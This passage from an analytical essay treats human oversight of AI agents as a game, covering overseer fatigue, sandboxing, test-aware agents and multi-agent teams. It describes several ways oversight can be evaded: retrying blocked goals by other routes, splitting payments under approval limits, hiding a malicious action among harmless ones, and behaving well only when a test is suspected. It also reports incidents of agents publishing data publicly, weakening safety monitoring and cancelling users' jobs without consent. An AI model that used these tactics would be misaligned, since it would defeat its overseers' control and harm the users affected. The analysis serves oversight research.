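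In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer must have access to the relevant cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. People are poorly suited to doing this through long periods of passive watching. They also warn that oversight can become symbolic, with a person taking the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

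A modeller can represent fatigue by adding a workload variable w, the share of recent steps that the overseer reviewed, to the state. After each step it changes to

w′ = 0.98w + 0.02 · 1[the overseer reviewed this step],

so a review raises the workload and a rest lowers it. The oversight operator becomes random and catches a dangerous action with a probability that falls as w rises, for instance

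d(w) = 0.95 − 0.45w.

These numbers are invented. The Markov property still holds because the next workload depends only on the current workload and the players' current actions.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 steps are risky and that the workload w has settled at the share of steps reviewed. An overseer who reviews only the risky steps has a workload of 0.1, catches 90.5% of them and misses about 1. An overseer who reviews everything has a workload of 1, catches 50% of the risky steps and misses 5. If detection stayed at 95%, both would miss 0.5 risky steps on average, and the 90 extra reviews would only waste time. With fatigue, each needless review adds 0.045 to the expected number of misses. If a miss carries a penalty of 40, as in the smart-lock scenario, each needless review adds 1.8 to the expected penalty, on top of the overseer's time.

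Selective review is still better here if the agent's requests are incomplete. If it asks about eight of the ten risky steps and nothing else, the overseer misses about 2.7 dangers, including the two that the agent never mentioned. Ten extra spot checks, chosen at random from the other steps, would raise this to about 2.9, because they tire the overseer more than they find. (Random checks could still be worthwhile as a deterrent if the agent gains from misconduct.)

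Adding workload to the model also rules out a simple way to show that the game has a potential function. In the server example, it was enough to assume that shutdown never happens, because the players' choices then no longer affected the next state. If each review raises the workload, their choices do affect the next state, so that argument no longer works, though a team game still has a potential function.

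In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a similar effect with 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time against a system that sent 88% of routine actions for review, and never against one that sent 26%.

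Companies can reduce the workload by letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that this reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. In the invented example, if the overseer had been reviewing all 100 steps and the 16 remaining reviews included every risky step, misses would fall from 5 to about 1.2. If the sandbox let some risky steps through unreviewed, much of that gain would disappear.

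Modeling loss of skill requires a second state variable that changes over months instead of minutes. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that neither variable captures. If a developer trains the agent on approvals from tired users, the agent may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve. This training would change the base policy σ, which the Oversight Game holds fixed.

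### Actions that the model leaves out

In the Oversight Game, a review settles what happens to each proposal, but a real agent can respond to a refusal by looking for another way to reach the same goal. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automated checker stopped it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes agents that stay within their permissions but exceed the scope of the task. If a user refuses a command because of its purpose, the agent may take the refusal to cover only that command.

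Suppose an overseer catches each harmful attempt with probability 0.9, and the agent tries up to four different routes to the same result. The chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, but an analyst who counts only single actions would put the risk at 10%. A modeller can include repeated attempts by recording refusals in the state, so that σ can specify a different route after each one.

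An agent may also avoid review by changing the size of its actions. In one scenario from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a payment split into small pieces got past the approval system every time, because no single piece required approval. A limit on the total amount stopped it every time.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) explains that the surrounding software determines which tools, credentials and permissions an agent has. An analyst therefore needs to examine that software as well as the model to list the agent's actions. Zhu and Cai also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. To represent this, a game needs a state that records whether monitoring is working and an action that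 can switch it off.

### Agents that recognise tests

Designers usually have to test an agent to learn how often it makes mistakes. In a game with partial observation, the agent's policy can depend on any signal it receives, including signs that it is in a test. The policy a designer estimates from tests may therefore differ from the one the agent follows in use.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 90% of tests, its measured violation rate is 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%. A designer who set the review rate from that figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of 10. The error would be smaller if the agent also suspected that some real tasks were tests, because it would behave well in those too.

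An agent that can recognise an audit can behave well only while being audited, so the audit no longer deters misconduct at other times. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues use 25 interviews with experts to assess how auditing before deployment, monitoring during use and investigating incidents may become harder.

Tests of human overseers may have a similar weakness. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. If this made them more careful than usual, real users would catch even fewer dangerous commands.

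### More than two players

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. In one task, the single agents and the teams had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. No program could both catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

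Teams using Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An estimate of one agent's policy, or of one team's behaviour on one task, is therefore a poor predictor of what another team will do.

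Agents in the sepsis teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, and less often tried to fix the harms they found. In a regression, differences in how often they tested, found harms and tried to fix them accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and give everyone a written safety specification. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and the same three behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

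The volunteer's dilemma from game theory offers a partial explanation. Suppose that any one of n agents can prevent an expected harm of 32 by asking for review, that each request reduces the shared payoff by 3, and that the overseer reviews whatever reaches her. A single agent always asks. With several agents, there is an equilibrium in which each asks at random, and the chance that nobody asks is (3/32)^(n/(n−1)), which is about 0.9% for two agents and 6.7% for eight. In another equilibrium, one agent always asks and the others never do. Naming a safety lead helps the team settle on this second equilibrium. The real gap probably has a less strategic cause as well, because the coders had instructions to complete one module each and tended to stay within them.

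The agents in a team may also serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. In all four settings, one agent serving everyone produced better group results than one agent per user. With the shared computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams of Opus 5 agents that could communicate achieved 30%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, 3.9 to 7.1 times per run.

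Modeling each user and agent as a separate two-player game would leave out these effects. When one user's agent cancels another user's job, the state of the second user's game changes although neither of its players has acted, and the second user has no proposal to review. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a study of route choice, recommends testing whole populations of agents, because sensible individual responses can produce a poor collective result.

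Agents can also interfere with each other by using up the same overseer's attention. Turan's simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch every danger if one agent sent ten requests. If ten agents sent ten requests each, the average detection rate would fall to about 56%, even though no agent would be asking more often.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that real-time oversight of systems with many agents may be infeasible, and that designers may have to build limits into such systems before deployment. When they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they also found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

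### Estimating the parameters

To get practical advice from a game model, a designer has to know the interaction costs, the probability and size of harm, and how reliable the overseer is. The direct cost of a review is the easiest of these to measure because it is mostly time.

The overseer's reliability is harder to measure, because a reliable overseer and an unreliable one can have nearly the same approval rate. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous. An overseer who refuses 95% of the dangerous requests and 2% of the safe ones approves about 97% overall, as does one who refuses only 15% of the dangerous requests and 2.8% of the safe ones. A company can tell the two apart by planting known errors in the agent's output, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. They suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is a form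 of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without overseeing any better.

Planted errors give only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. With 20 planted errors and a true detection rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for Anthropic's figure of 13.6%, which is based on 1,053 testers. Estimating rare risks also requires many observations. If an agent completes 300 steps without an accident, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 1% per step.

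Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses an agent that learns from labelled past runs how likely it is to succeed and can hand the task to a stronger helper. At the final step it should do so if its chance of success is below

q − γ/L,

where q is the helper's chance of success, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the loss from a wrong answer. With q = 0.95, γ = 3 and L = 40, the threshold is 87.5%. If q is really 0.6, the threshold falls to 52.5%, and an agent that uses the first figure will hand over many tasks that it would do better itself. Shaikh proves that the excess cost also depends on how well the agent's estimate of its own success matches reality. The main danger is an agent that is confident and wrong, because it never asks. The limit on excess cost shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled runs, so halving it takes four times as many.

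Errors in some parameters matter more than errors in others. The table changes one number at a time in the guest-list step of the smart-lock scenario, where the expected harm is 32 and each interaction cost is 3.

| Assumption | Play, trust | Ask, oversee |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | −32 | −6 |
| Both interaction costs doubled | −32 | −12 |
| Chance of a mistake halved | −16 | −6 |
| Review catches 50% of mistakes | −32 | −22 |
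| Review catches 13.6% of mistakes | −32 | −33.6 |

Review remains worthwhile if the costs double or the risk halves, but not if the overseer catches fewer than about 19% of mistakes. Anthropic's testers were below that level even early in their sessions. The comparison is imperfect, because they were judging commands rather than guest lists, and someone who barely reads a prompt spends less effort than the assumed value of 3. Still, the result depends much more on the overseer's reliability than on the costs or the risk.

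In auditing games, a small error in estimating the agent's gain can reverse the result. In the example where the solver gained 0.5 from a misaligned answer and lost 2 if a check exposed it, any audit rate above 25% was enough to deter the solver. If the gain is really 0.6, the rate must be above 30%, so a rate of 27% would be too low.

The assumed rate of fatigue can change which policy looks best. *Approve What, Exactly?* compared rules for when to ask a person for approval, and their ranking changed with this rate in what the paper treats as a sensitivity test. It concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The best policy varied less in Turan's simulation, sending 64% of actions to the reviewer at a capacity of 10 or 25 and 72% at a capacity of 50. But the share of dangerous actions that got through under that policy ranged from 56% down to 22%.

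Modellers can reply that simple games isolate incentives and do not forecast what a particular company will experience. Turan takes this position, claiming only to show the shape of the curve and calling for a study with real people to measure its level. The reply is fair for results that hold across a wide range of numbers. For example, an agent that loses something by asking gains nothing from it if nobody ever reads its requests, whatever the size of the loss. But the shape of a curve can also depend on an assumption. In the workload example, reviewing everything was worse than reviewing only the risky steps. If the overseer cannot tell which steps are risky and picks them at random, more review is always safer, even with the same fatigue. The overseer then misses 6.4 dangers on average when reviewing half the steps and 5 when reviewing all of them.
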